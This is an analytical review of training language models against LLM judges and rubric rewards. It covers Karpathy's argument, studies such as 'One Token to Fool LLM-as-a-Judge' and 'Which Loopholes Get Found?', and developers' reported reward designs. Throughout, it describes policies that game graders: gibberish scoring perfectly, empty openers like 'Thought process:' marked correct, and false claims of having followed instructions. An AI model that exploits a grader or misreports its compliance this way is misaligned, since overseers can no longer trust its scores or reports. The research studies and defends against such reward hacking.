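Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, argued in October 2025 that a policy trained against an LLM judge is almost certain to find inputs that fool it, because the judge has billions of parameters. He was speaking in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked why step rewards hadn't replaced outcome rewards. Karpathy also criticised outcome rewards, which he compared to "sucking supervision through a straw" because minutes of work yield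 a single number. But he said it isn't obvious how to give partial credit automatically. Labs try to do it by showing a judge a partial solution and the right answer, and asking how well the student is doing. He said such training might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

Karpathy gave an example from a training run on mathematics problems in which the reward jumped to a perfect score. The model's solutions started out sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as correct with 100% probability. The judge had never seen such text in training, so it had not learned to give it a low score. Developers can add the string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy said the retrained judge would still have "an infinity" of other inputs that fool it, though they would probably get harder to find with each round of retraining.

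The argument applies equally to judges of final outputs, although Patel asked about partial solutions, because it depends on the grader being a large learned model and not on what that model grades. The judge in the example seems to have graded whole solutions. Grading only the output stops a policy from getting more reward by padding its steps, but it doesn't help if the judge gives full marks to nonsense.

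### Do policies find the inputs that fool a judge?

The argument holds only if some inputs fool judges and ordinary training leads a policy to those inputs before the developers stop training.

At least some reward models score gibberish higher than coherent answers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), a policy writes text and a fixed random mapping swaps its tokens for others, so the reward model receives only gibberish. At first, about 1.1% of the gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. By the end of reinforcement learning, all of it did, with a mean reward of 43.8 against 17.5 for GPT-5's answers.

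It is less clear that an ordinary policy would learn to fool the judge with gibberish. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a policy already produces occasionally. At a success rate of 1.1%, a group of 64 attempts has about an even chance of containing one that beats GPT-5's answer, which is often enough to learn from. But the mapping forced this policy to produce gibberish, while a normal policy rarely does, and the usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy discourages it further. Karpathy's anecdote suggests that an ordinary policy can still learn to do this, though he gave no details of the judge or the training. The exploits in published experiments are often readable, like the greetings that fooled the PRM in the PURE experiments.

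The timing of reward hacking varies a lot. In one of those PURE runs, it began at training step 270. Gunjal and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini for 300 steps and still got better policies, and a Huawei team trained for 1,000 steps without a collapse, with a judge scoring roughly two-fifths of the criteria. Training steps differ in how much data they use and how large the update is, so these counts are only roughly comparable. Still, Karpathy's limit of 10 or 20 steps looks too pessimistic as a general rule.

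His point about patching predates the interview. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed training agents to search for a reward model's weaknesses, having users review what the agents found, and adding those cases to the training data. It warned that this might take too much data to be practical. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a reply to the interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that fixing the examples one at a time would fail and thought developers would need a way to spot them automatically.

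Automated searches for inputs that fool a reward model do help. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to generate such inputs, then trains the reward model on them. The resulting reward models were harder to hack and produced better policies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters drifted less from their starting point when trained with hardened reward models, and that an LLM judge preferred their answers. Strong hardening didn't significantly improve those preference scores over medium hardening. These results fit Karpathy's concession that fooling inputs get harder to find, but they don't show that none remain. Some of his worry also still applies because the preference scores came from an LLM judge, which could itself be fooled.

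### Sending each criterion to a rule or a judge

If developers can't make judges safe, they can still use them less. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the Huawei team's paper, applies this idea to each rubric criterion separately. Its method, RLR3, trains models that answer questions about images. Many of these questions have an exact final answer, but the rubric may also include criteria that no rule can check, such as whether an explanation means the same as a reference text.

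The models that write the rubric mark whether each criterion can be checked by a rule. If it can, a language model called the extractor copies the relevant value from the policy's answer, and ordinary code compares that value with the correct one. The code can compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points or boxes in an image. It accepts 2/3, for example, when the correct value is 4/6. For the remaining criteria, the same language model acts as a judge and awards 0, 0.5 or 1.

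Two restrictions keep the extractor from acting as a judge. First, rubric writers may not reduce a complicated claim, such as a man wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle, to a single true-or-false value for the code to check. If they did, the extractor would have to decide whether the claim was true, and the code's check would depend on that judgement. Second, the extractor can't see the correct value, which it might copy, or the image, from which it might work out the answer itself. The judge can't see the image either.

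In the data used to train and test this grading model, rules could check 61% of the criteria, and about 85% of the questions had at least one such criterion. The team trained the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on each of three public datasets, once with a plain answer check and once with RLR3. The model's average score on 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 before training to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the answer check, and to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with RLR3. RLR3's gains over the answer check are modest, and the team chose the best checkpoint of each run by its average on the same benchmarks. Scores tended to level off or decline earlier in training under the answer check than under RLR3, so a reward that can't be influenced by a response's wording doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

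This comparison shows that adding rubric criteria to an answer check can help, but not that rules work better than judges, because the team didn't train a policy with a judge scoring every criterion. An audit of the grading model gives better evidence on that question. The team took 1,000 ordinary answers and built 1,000 bad ones, 250 of each of four kinds, and measured how often the grading model gave the bad ones credit they didn't deserve.

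| Setting | Accuracy on ordinary answers | No final answer | Off-topic | Wrong but plausible | Built to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No rules, only a judge | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

Rules catch bad answers that a judge accepts, but they hardly change accuracy on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only ordinary answers would see no reason to use them. One question was which part of a power station uses coal and water to make steam. A deceptive answer described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. The extractor found no value to copy, so the code gave 0, while the judge gave full credit because the description matched what a boiler does. The judge also accepted an answer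 that buried a list of book prices in contour integrals and never said which book was cheapest.

Even a few undeserved passes can matter in training. Suppose that eight attempts at a hard question all fail, but the judge accepts one bluff. Under GRPO, the bluff gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so the policy learns more from the bluff than from any other attempt. False positives do the most damage on questions the policy can't yet answer, because there are no correct attempts to reward alongside them.

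The rules reduced these errors by only about a quarter on answers with no conclusion and 15% on deceptive ones. Hiding information from the grading model had about as large an effect. On deceptive answers, criteria checked by a rule still got undeserved credit 21.4% of the time, presumably because the extractor is a language model and sometimes supplies a value that the answer never commits to. Models also write the rubrics and label the data that trains the grader. RLR3 therefore relies less on models' judgement but still needs it, and Karpathy's argument still applies to the steps that depend on it.

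### Judges that run code before deciding

Another approach keeps the judge but has it gather evidence. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, built a judge called ReVeR that can write and run short Python programs. One 4-billion-parameter model writes a rubric from the user's request alone, and another scores each answer separately. The judge decides which criteria a program can check, such as word counts, forbidden terms or valid formatting, and runs up to three programs. It assesses qualities such as relevance and reasoning by reading the answer.

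The rubric separates *hard rules*, which an answer passes or fails, from *principles*, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. If an answer passes $h$ hard rules and its scores on the principles average $m$, the reward is

$$S = h + \frac{m}{101}$$

The principles together can add at most 100/101, slightly less than one hard rule, so an eloquent answer can't make up for breaking a rule. A hard rule also counts as broken if the judge lacks the evidence to decide.

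One test prompt asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. The first answer has 16 and the second has 13, and neither recommends a college. ReVeR counted the letters with a program, scored the answers 3.10 and 2.00, and ranked the first higher in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, which Xu and colleagues trained together with its rubric writer, judges only by reading. Its rubric included the same rule, but it ranked the second answer higher every time. With the answers in one order, it judged that only the second met the rule, and in the other order it judged that neither did.

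Across eleven sets of answer pairs, ReVeR picked the better answer 69.1% of the time and Rubric-ARM, which is twice its size, 66.3%. The lead came mostly from prompts with explicit instructions. On pairs built from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, ReVeR scored 83.3% and Rubric-ARM 70.8%. On one set of ordinary chat, ReVeR scored 85.4% and Rubric-ARM 89.4%. The two systems also differ in their base models, training data and way of writing rubrics, so the lead can't be attributed entirely to ReVeR's tools. With the same tools, the untrained base model averaged only 57.0%.

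Liu and Wang then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for about 540 steps with each of several judges. MulDimIF is another test of instruction following, and Arena-Hard measures how highly an LLM judge rates the answers. The last column counts how many of the policy's 541 IFEval answers include an explicit claim to have followed the instructions.

| Judge used in training | IFEval, strict | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Claims of compliance |
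|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 1 |
| Rubric-RM, reads only | 75.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM, reads only | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 56 |
| ReVeR | 76.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 2 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 2 |

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM learned to tell the judge that it had followed instructions while following them less. Such claims would not change the result of a program that checks a rule directly, for example by counting words. After training, the policy broke 63% of MulDimIF's capitalisation rules, compared with 4% before. Yet it did best on Arena-Hard, so a developer who tracked only that benchmark would have chosen it. Its score rose by 12 points on a looser version of IFEval, which also tests each answer with its first or last line removed, so much of the harm came from text it had added before or after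 its answers.

This is a realistic case of what Karpathy feared, with ordinary sentences in place of gibberish. But Rubric-RM also judges by reading alone, and the policy trained with it made such a claim only once, so a judge without tools doesn't always lead to this behaviour. Xu and colleagues had also reported that training with Rubric-ARM improved the same base policy. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so their result shows that this can happen within a few hundred steps, but not how often.

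### Work that rules can't check

Rules cover most of the criteria in these experiments because the tasks suit them. In a November 2025 post quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy said that to train on a task, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts and get a reward for the result. In another post, quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy contrasted unit tests, which pass or fail, with writing, which is "much harder to explicitly judge". Advice, essays and explanations have the same problem. Code can check the length of first-aid advice for a burn, but a rule that looks for the words "cool water" would also accept "never use cool water".

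Tools don't help much here either. On instruction-following prompts from RubricBench, a set of comparisons with expert-written rubrics, ReVeR chose the better answer about 76% of the time when a hard rule decided the comparison, but only 43% to 47% of the time when principles decided it, which is worse than chance. Training the rubric writer to separate good answers from bad ones made its rubrics rely more on principles, because graded scores break ties. Hard rules fell from 66% to 53% of the criteria on these prompts, as the rubrics lost requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish and gained general qualities such as accuracy.

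Refusing to train on work that is hard to verify also has a drawback. In his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy says that models are strongest where labs can verify results and remain rough elsewhere. He describes code that works but is bloated and brittle, and suspects that training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough.

People who hold this view therefore mostly propose limiting the judge instead of excluding it. RLR3 hides information from its judge and gives no reward for extra qualities if a response fails an essential criterion. PURE mixes in known answers for a tenth of its problems. In the 2025 interview, Karpathy hoped for a different kind of training, in which a model reviews its own solutions and learns from synthetic examples. He had seen no convincing demonstration of it at the scale of a leading lab.

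By April 2026 he was more optimistic about judges. He told an audience of company founders that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that even for writing "a council of LLM judges" would probably give something reasonable. A council makes it harder to exploit one judge's peculiar mistakes, but not mistakes that all the judges share. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reviews earlier work in which combining several reward models slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

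## What AI developers report using

Several AI developers now train large models against LLM judges with rubrics, and Tencent has measured a gain from doing so in a deployed product. The developers' reports don't show that these judges have replaced process reward models (PRMs) in practice. The reports most clearly describe judges replacing reward models trained on human preferences. Some developers instead added judges to the rewards they already used, and MiniMax says it uses dense process rewards for long tasks.

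### Replacing a PRM or replacing a preference model

Developers have used scalar reward models trained on preferences mostly for chat, writing and other work that has no answer to check. They have used process reward models (PRMs) mostly in mathematics, where the main alternative is to check the final answer.

A rubric judge that grades finished answers can replace a preference model without changing how training assigns credit. With either score, GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage. The judge's score may be more accurate or easier to explain, but this swap doesn't test whether rewarding each step helps.

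Showing that judges replaced process reward models (PRMs) would require a report from a developer that used a PRM and then switched to a judge. The closest case is DeepSeek, which tried a PRM for R1 and gave it up, but it rewarded R1's reasoning mainly with rules that checked answers, not with a judge and a rubric.

### DeepSeek-V4: the policy as its own judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek used rules and test cases to reward the models on tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek says developers have traditionally trained a scalar reward model on many human annotations. It says it stopped doing this for V4 and instead prepared "rubric-guided" training data and used a generative reward model, a judge that writes out its assessment, to score the policy's work.

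DeepSeek uses the policy itself as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains the same network to do both jobs. DeepSeek argues that the network's reasoning ability therefore improves its judgements. The company says the method produces highly robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

DeepSeek's account of the judge includes no ablation to support these claims. A useful ablation would compare V4 with a version trained on a scalar reward model's scores. A judge that shares a network with the policy may miss the policy's mistakes. QwQ, for example, accepted most of its own wrong attempts at a competition problem. Training the judge on human annotations should reduce such errors, but DeepSeek doesn't say by how much.

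DeepSeek also doesn't make clear whether the judge sees the whole rollout or only the finished response. It says the judge evaluates "policy trajectories", which usually means full records of rollouts, including reasoning and tool calls. If the judge scores how the policy worked, V4 uses a form of process reward, like the whole-rollout scores in Orchard and SWE-TRACE, but if it scores only finished responses, V4 uses an outcome reward.

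Before V4, DeepSeek had already used V3 to give feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per judgement, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). On RewardBench, a test of how well judges pick the better of two answers, V3 scored 87.0% with one vote and 89.6% with six, compared with 86.7% for the best GPT-4o version. R1, released a month after V3, still used learned preference models in its last round of training, whereas V4 dropped these scalar models.

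### Yuanbao Search: replacing models trained on clicks

The best-measured case is Tencent's Yuanbao Search, an AI search engine in which a language model reads a few documents and writes one answer. In *From Relevance to Utility*, Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that retrieves about 1,000 documents, ranks them, keeps about 20 and then selects 3 to 8 for the answer. They use a rubric judge to train the selector policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, not the model that writes the answer.

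To write a rubric, the team has three language models answer the user's query with live web search. It extracts criteria from the answers, merges them, and uses the top 15 documents for comparison to make them more specific. For a query about a new tablet, "performance" might become a particular speed increase that the documents should mention. The team checks figures, names and recent facts against search results before adding them to the rubric. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then scores each selection of documents by adding the weights of the criteria it covers and subtracting points for faults.

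The selector makes eight attempts at each query, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. The team doesn't give the others a negative advantage, because that would discourage every choice in a poor selection, including the good ones. Instead, for each of these attempts, it trains the selector to imitate the best one, more strongly the larger the gap between their scores. If four attempts scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the mean would be 0.6. GRPO would reinforce the first, and the other three would add imitation of the first with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. This avoids one harm of giving a whole rollout a single score, without needing a reward for each choice.

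The team ran the new system on 5% of Yuanbao's traffic for 14 days. Human raters then compared its answers with the old system's on 1,000 queries, without knowing which was which.

| Component trained with rubrics | Wins minus losses, as a share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Retrieval only | +0.40% |
| Ranking only | +3.94% |
| Selection only | +4.82% |
| All three | +8.52% |

The last figure is the share of queries where raters preferred the new answer minus the share where they preferred the old one, though Lu and colleagues describe it as an 8.52% improvement in answer quality. Raters would produce about the same figure if, out of 1,000 queries, they preferred the new answer for 300, preferred the old one for 215, and saw no difference in the rest. The result is still stronger than most in this field because people judged the answers and the queries came from real users.

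Reinforcement learning's contribution is less clear. In offline tests, the old selector scored 9.45 for the usefulness of the documents it chose, and a version that only imitated a stronger model's choices scored 9.70. GRPO without imitation of the best attempt scored 9.68, and the full method scored 9.73. Since the stronger model's choices also followed the rubrics, the online gain is good evidence that rubrics can produce useful training data, but weaker evidence for using them as rewards.

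The rubrics made the judge more accurate, raising its agreement with human raters from 68.7% to 79.3% on 2,000 pairs of document sets. Among the changes made to the rubrics, removing the negative criteria lowered agreement the most, to 72.8%, while giving all criteria equal weight lowered it only to 79.0%. In the medical experiments with *Rubrics as Rewards* and RubricHub, negative criteria made no difference or made results worse. They may matter more in search because one outdated or contradictory document can spoil an answer.

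The ranker Tencent replaced had learned from clicks, and the selector it replaced had learned from production feedback and signals such as clicks and time spent on a page. Both learned indirectly from people's reactions, as preference models do, so they were closer to preference models than to PRMs.

### Judges working alongside older rewards

Moonshot and Zhipu, two other Chinese developers, report using judges without saying that the judges replaced anything.

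Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, judged its own answers to open-ended questions by comparing them in pairs against rubrics. Some of these rubrics were meant specifically to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot also kept training the judge on tasks with checkable results, hoping this would improve its more subjective judgements.

*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot uses judges more broadly to train K2's successor. The company uses rules to reward results on reasoning and agent tasks with verifiable solutions. It also applies judges "on top of verified reward signals" for chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts. The judges assess qualities that rules can't easily measure, such as helpfulness, the right level of detail and visual appeal. For a coding agent, tests could establish that a web page works and a judge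 could assess how it looks. Moonshot uses several rubrics for different kinds of task to keep a policy from succeeding by exploiting one set of preferences.

K2.5 also describes image tasks in which the policy can earn partial credit without a judge. When the policy counts objects, its reward depends on how far its answer is from the correct number, so if there are 12 birds, an answer of 11 can earn more than 5. When it copies text from an image, the reward depends on how many edits would correct the copy. When it locates an object, the reward depends on how much its box overlaps the correct one.

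Moonshot has since released a newer model with 2.8 trillion parameters and further reinforcement learning (*Kimi K3*, 2026), so K2.5's reward system may no longer reflect the company's current practice.

In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu describes separate reward systems for reasoning and for general tasks. For mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools, Zhipu assigns a judge or an automatic evaluation system to each domain and source of problems. These return only pass or fail, so a judge in this role works like an answer check.

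For writing, translation, role-play and general questions, Zhipu combines rules, learned outcome reward models and generative judges because each has different weaknesses. Rules are precise but cover only what code can express. Outcome reward models are efficient and their scores vary little, but policies exploit them more easily than generative judges, whose scores are noisier.

Zhipu kept learned reward models, which take less compute, for their steadiness, while DeepSeek abandoned scalar reward models and relied on a judge. Neither company reports an experiment comparing the two approaches, so their choices show that both can work at large scale but not which is better.

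### Dense signals in long tasks and final training

MiniMax provides the strongest evidence against the idea that grading final outputs has replaced everything else. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) covers several models, from M2 to M2.7, that the company built mainly for agent tasks. Rollouts can reach 192,000 tokens and include thousands of actions, and MiniMax calls outcome rewards "insufficient for credit assignment" at that length. Its reward for step t is

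$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}$$

The process term penalises mixed languages and malformed tool calls, and it rewards well-structured reasoning steps. The speed term rewards finishing sooner than a reference time, which encourages the agent to run tools in parallel. The last term measures performance on the task, and the constants α and β weight the other two. The credit for an action is the sum of its reward and all later rewards, minus a baseline.

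Suppose an agent takes four actions and succeeds, earning a reward of 1 at the end, but its second action is a malformed tool call that incurs a penalty of 0.2. Ignoring speed and the baseline, the four actions get credits of 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. A plain outcome reward would give all four the same credit. The penalty also lowers the credit for the first action, which may not have contributed to the error.

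These process rewards assess less than a process reward model (PRM) is meant to. Code can detect a malformed call but not a poorly chosen one, so an agent that opens the wrong file with a correctly written command loses no reward until the mistake affects the result. MiniMax doesn't mention a learned PRM or explain how it decides that a reasoning step is well structured.

Adding the rewards up also creates the incentive Cheng and colleagues warned about, since a policy might get more reward by writing extra well-structured steps. The speed term discourages this, but MiniMax doesn't say whether the problem arose. It says dense rewards substantially improve credit assignment but gives no ablation with that claim. The report is therefore good evidence that a major developer found outcome rewards inadequate for long tasks, but it doesn't measure how much the process rewards helped.

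MiniMax also uses rubric judges, mainly to select training data. When a policy builds an application, a judge agent installs it, tries its buttons and forms in a browser, and grades its appearance. The judge must give evidence for each pass or fail. MiniMax immediately rejects applications that don't run and uses the pass rate to choose which rollouts to keep for training. For office work that a machine can't fully check, it compares the finished files and the record of how the policy produced them, then applies a rubric.

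DeepSeek and Zhipu provide dense signals in another way, through *distillation*, which trains one model to match another's outputs. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then trained the final model to match more than ten of these specialists on text that the final model generated. This replaced the stage where DeepSeek previously used reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks.

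Zhipu uses a similar final stage to recover skills that GLM-5 lost as it moved from one kind of training to the next. The teachers are checkpoints saved at the end of earlier stages. Leaving aside small differences between its training and generation software, the advantage of a token $y_t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$ is the probability the teacher gives the token, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy gives it. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. Each token gets its own advantage, so Zhipu needs only one rollout per prompt. DeepSeek considers estimates from single tokens too noisy, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every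 token in the vocabulary.

This formula resembles PRIME's token reward, but it rewards whatever the teacher would have been likely to write, including the teacher's mistakes, rather than correct steps. DeepSeek's specialists also learned through GRPO, with a judge scoring the tasks that are hard to verify. The judge's scores therefore influence the final model only indirectly, through specialists that correct it token by token. Although DeepSeek is the developer that relies most openly on a judge, its last stage of training does not give each finished output a single score.

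### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

The evidence about OpenAI comes from the press. Reports in 2025 described a "universal verifier", a language model that consults various sources to check and grade another model's answers. Some readers concluded that OpenAI had used it to extend reinforcement learning to work that is hard to verify, and that it explained the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

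*Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, an article in The Information, cited two people involved in the work as saying that a new OpenAI model's published gains largely disappeared when researchers turned it into a version that could chat with customers. If training on checkable problems had improved the model mainly on those problems, an LLM judge that could grade other kinds of answers would have been an obvious next step.

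The Olympiad result is public, but evidence of the verifier's part in it comes from press reports and inference. The reports leave the verifier's technical details unclear, including whether it used rubrics and whether it graded reasoning steps or only answers. OpenAI released PRM800K in 2023, so a switch from a PRM to a judge in its main models would be the clearest example of a judge replacing step-level rewards. The reports don't establish that OpenAI made this switch, or what the verifier replaced.

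### What silence about PRMs can show

The table sorts these accounts by what each says its reward replaced.

| Developer and model | Date | Task | Source of reward | What it replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open-ended questions | The model's own judgements, with voting | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI, according to the press | 2025 | Work that is hard to verify | A model that researches and grades answers | Unknown |
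| Moonshot, Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | Chat; coding and search agents | Judges, on top of verified rewards | Nothing stated |
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | February 2026 | Reasoning | Pass or fail from judges or evaluation systems | Nothing stated |
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | February 2026 | Writing and general questions | Rules, outcome reward models and judges | Nothing stated |
| MiniMax, M2 to M2.7 | May 2026 | Long agent tasks | Task performance, process rewards and speed | Nothing; process rewards supplement the outcome |
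| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Work that is hard to verify | The policy as its own judge, with rubric-guided data | Scalar reward models trained on human annotations |
| Tencent, Yuanbao Search | November 2026 | Selecting documents | A judge with a rubric | A selector trained on relevance and user behaviour |

None of these accounts describes a judge replacing a PRM. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek don't mention PRMs when they describe the rewards for these models, which makes it somewhat less likely that they used one. How much less likely depends on how often developers that use PRMs report it. Suppose that half of all developers used one and that 70% of those reported it. Out of 100 developers, 15 users and all 50 non-users would not mention PRMs, so a developer that didn't mention them would have a 23% chance of having used one. If only 30% of users reported it, the chance would be 41%.

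A developer's silence about process reward models (PRMs) is even weaker evidence that it replaced them, because a developer that never tried them would also say nothing. DeepSeek's account of its failed attempt to use a PRM for R1 is valuable partly because companies seldom publish what didn't work.

Developers may also judge steps outside reinforcement learning. When Zhipu fine-tunes GLM-5 on agent rollouts, it leaves the mistakes in the text but doesn't train the model to reproduce them, so the model can learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. This requires identifying the mistakes first, which is similar to what a process reward model (PRM) does. MiniMax likewise scores written reasoning against a rubric before adding it to its training data.

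Apart from the press reports about OpenAI, all of these accounts come from Chinese companies, most of which release their models' weights and publish long technical reports. These accounts are poor evidence about what Anthropic, Google or OpenAI use to train their strongest models.

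## Which judge errors a model learns to exploit

Every LLM judge makes mistakes, but a policy learns to exploit only some of them. A mistake does lasting harm when the judge makes it consistently and the policy sometimes writes answers that trigger it. Recent experiments measure which mistakes meet both conditions and how well proposed remedies work.

### Judges that accept almost empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with known answers, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether each response matched the reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the model's responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openers with nothing after them. The judge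 marked about 90% of these responses correct.

The judge had the right answer each time, so a reference answer evidently doesn't protect every judge from hacking. DeepSeek had reported that model graders resisted hacking when they had one.

The team then tested ten strings on a range of judges, using five sets of questions in mathematics and other subjects. Four of the strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of the ten contains an answer, so a judge should always reject them. The worst case below is the combination of string and question set that fooled the judge most often.

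| Judge | Average rate of acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, the proposed remedy | 0.1% | 2.9% |

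Among the Qwen2.5 models that graded ordinary answers well, those with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted the strings more often than those with 7 and 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge solves the problem itself and then compares the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the response. In support of this explanation, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, where judges often need the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

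Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average rate to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The team's main remedy was to train a judge on examples of empty answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as incorrect, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting judge, Master-RM, almost never accepted the ten strings, although they didn't appear in its training data. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same base model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, agreed with human graders about as well and accepted the strings only 1.1% of the time on average. The fragments helped mainly with the worst cases, and most of the improvement over the untrained model probably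 came from the ordinary examples.

A fixed list of strings also can't cover everything a policy might write. When the team searched a large collection of text for phrases similar to the ones they had tested, they soon found more that fooled the judges. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

### Which flaws training finds

A judge's error rate on a list of bad answers doesn't show whether training with that judge will fail. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares a small DeepSeek model used as a judge with a version fine-tuned for grading. The fine-tuned version scored higher on standard accuracy tests, but a policy exploited it until training collapsed. Training with the original model stayed stable, although that model also accepted many nonsense answers.

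Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates to get a pattern's *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here N is the number of responses in a training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the judge accepts the pattern as correct. Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards the pattern earns per step when training begins.

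The team tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small policy solving math problems with whole-number answers. They studied 14 patterns from earlier work, including a lone "{", "Thought process:", instructions to the grader and bare claims that the answer is correct. On its own, the policy produced one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, far too few for training to reinforce.

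The team therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with the bad strings, and fine-tuned the policy on the result. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern replaced 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. Because this changed a pattern's frequency but not its false-positive rate with a given judge, the team could separate the effects of the two.

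They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. They trained all three versions of the policy with each of four judges, once on easy problems and once on hard ones (24 runs). They used the other three judges to train the three versions on hard problems only (nine runs). The last three runs were controls that used a policy with no planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 responses. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong answers that followed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

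Policies exploited the judge in 12 runs, all with planted patterns and hard problems. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern multiplied by how often the policy produces that pattern. The first pattern exploited had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

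The 12 runs start from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more versions, each with two planted patterns chosen so that exposure favoured one and a single factor favoured the other. The planted patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with about a quarter in the main runs. The team recorded its predictions before training, and the policy first exploited the pattern favoured by exposure in all six runs.

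### A worked example

In one of these runs, the policy had learned two ways to claim its answer was correct without justifying it. It either made grand claims about "advanced algorithms" and ended by declaring the answer correct, or wrote "Correct." followed by a statement that it would prove this from some theorems.

| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Judge accepts it | Undeserved rewards per step |
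|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| Promise of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

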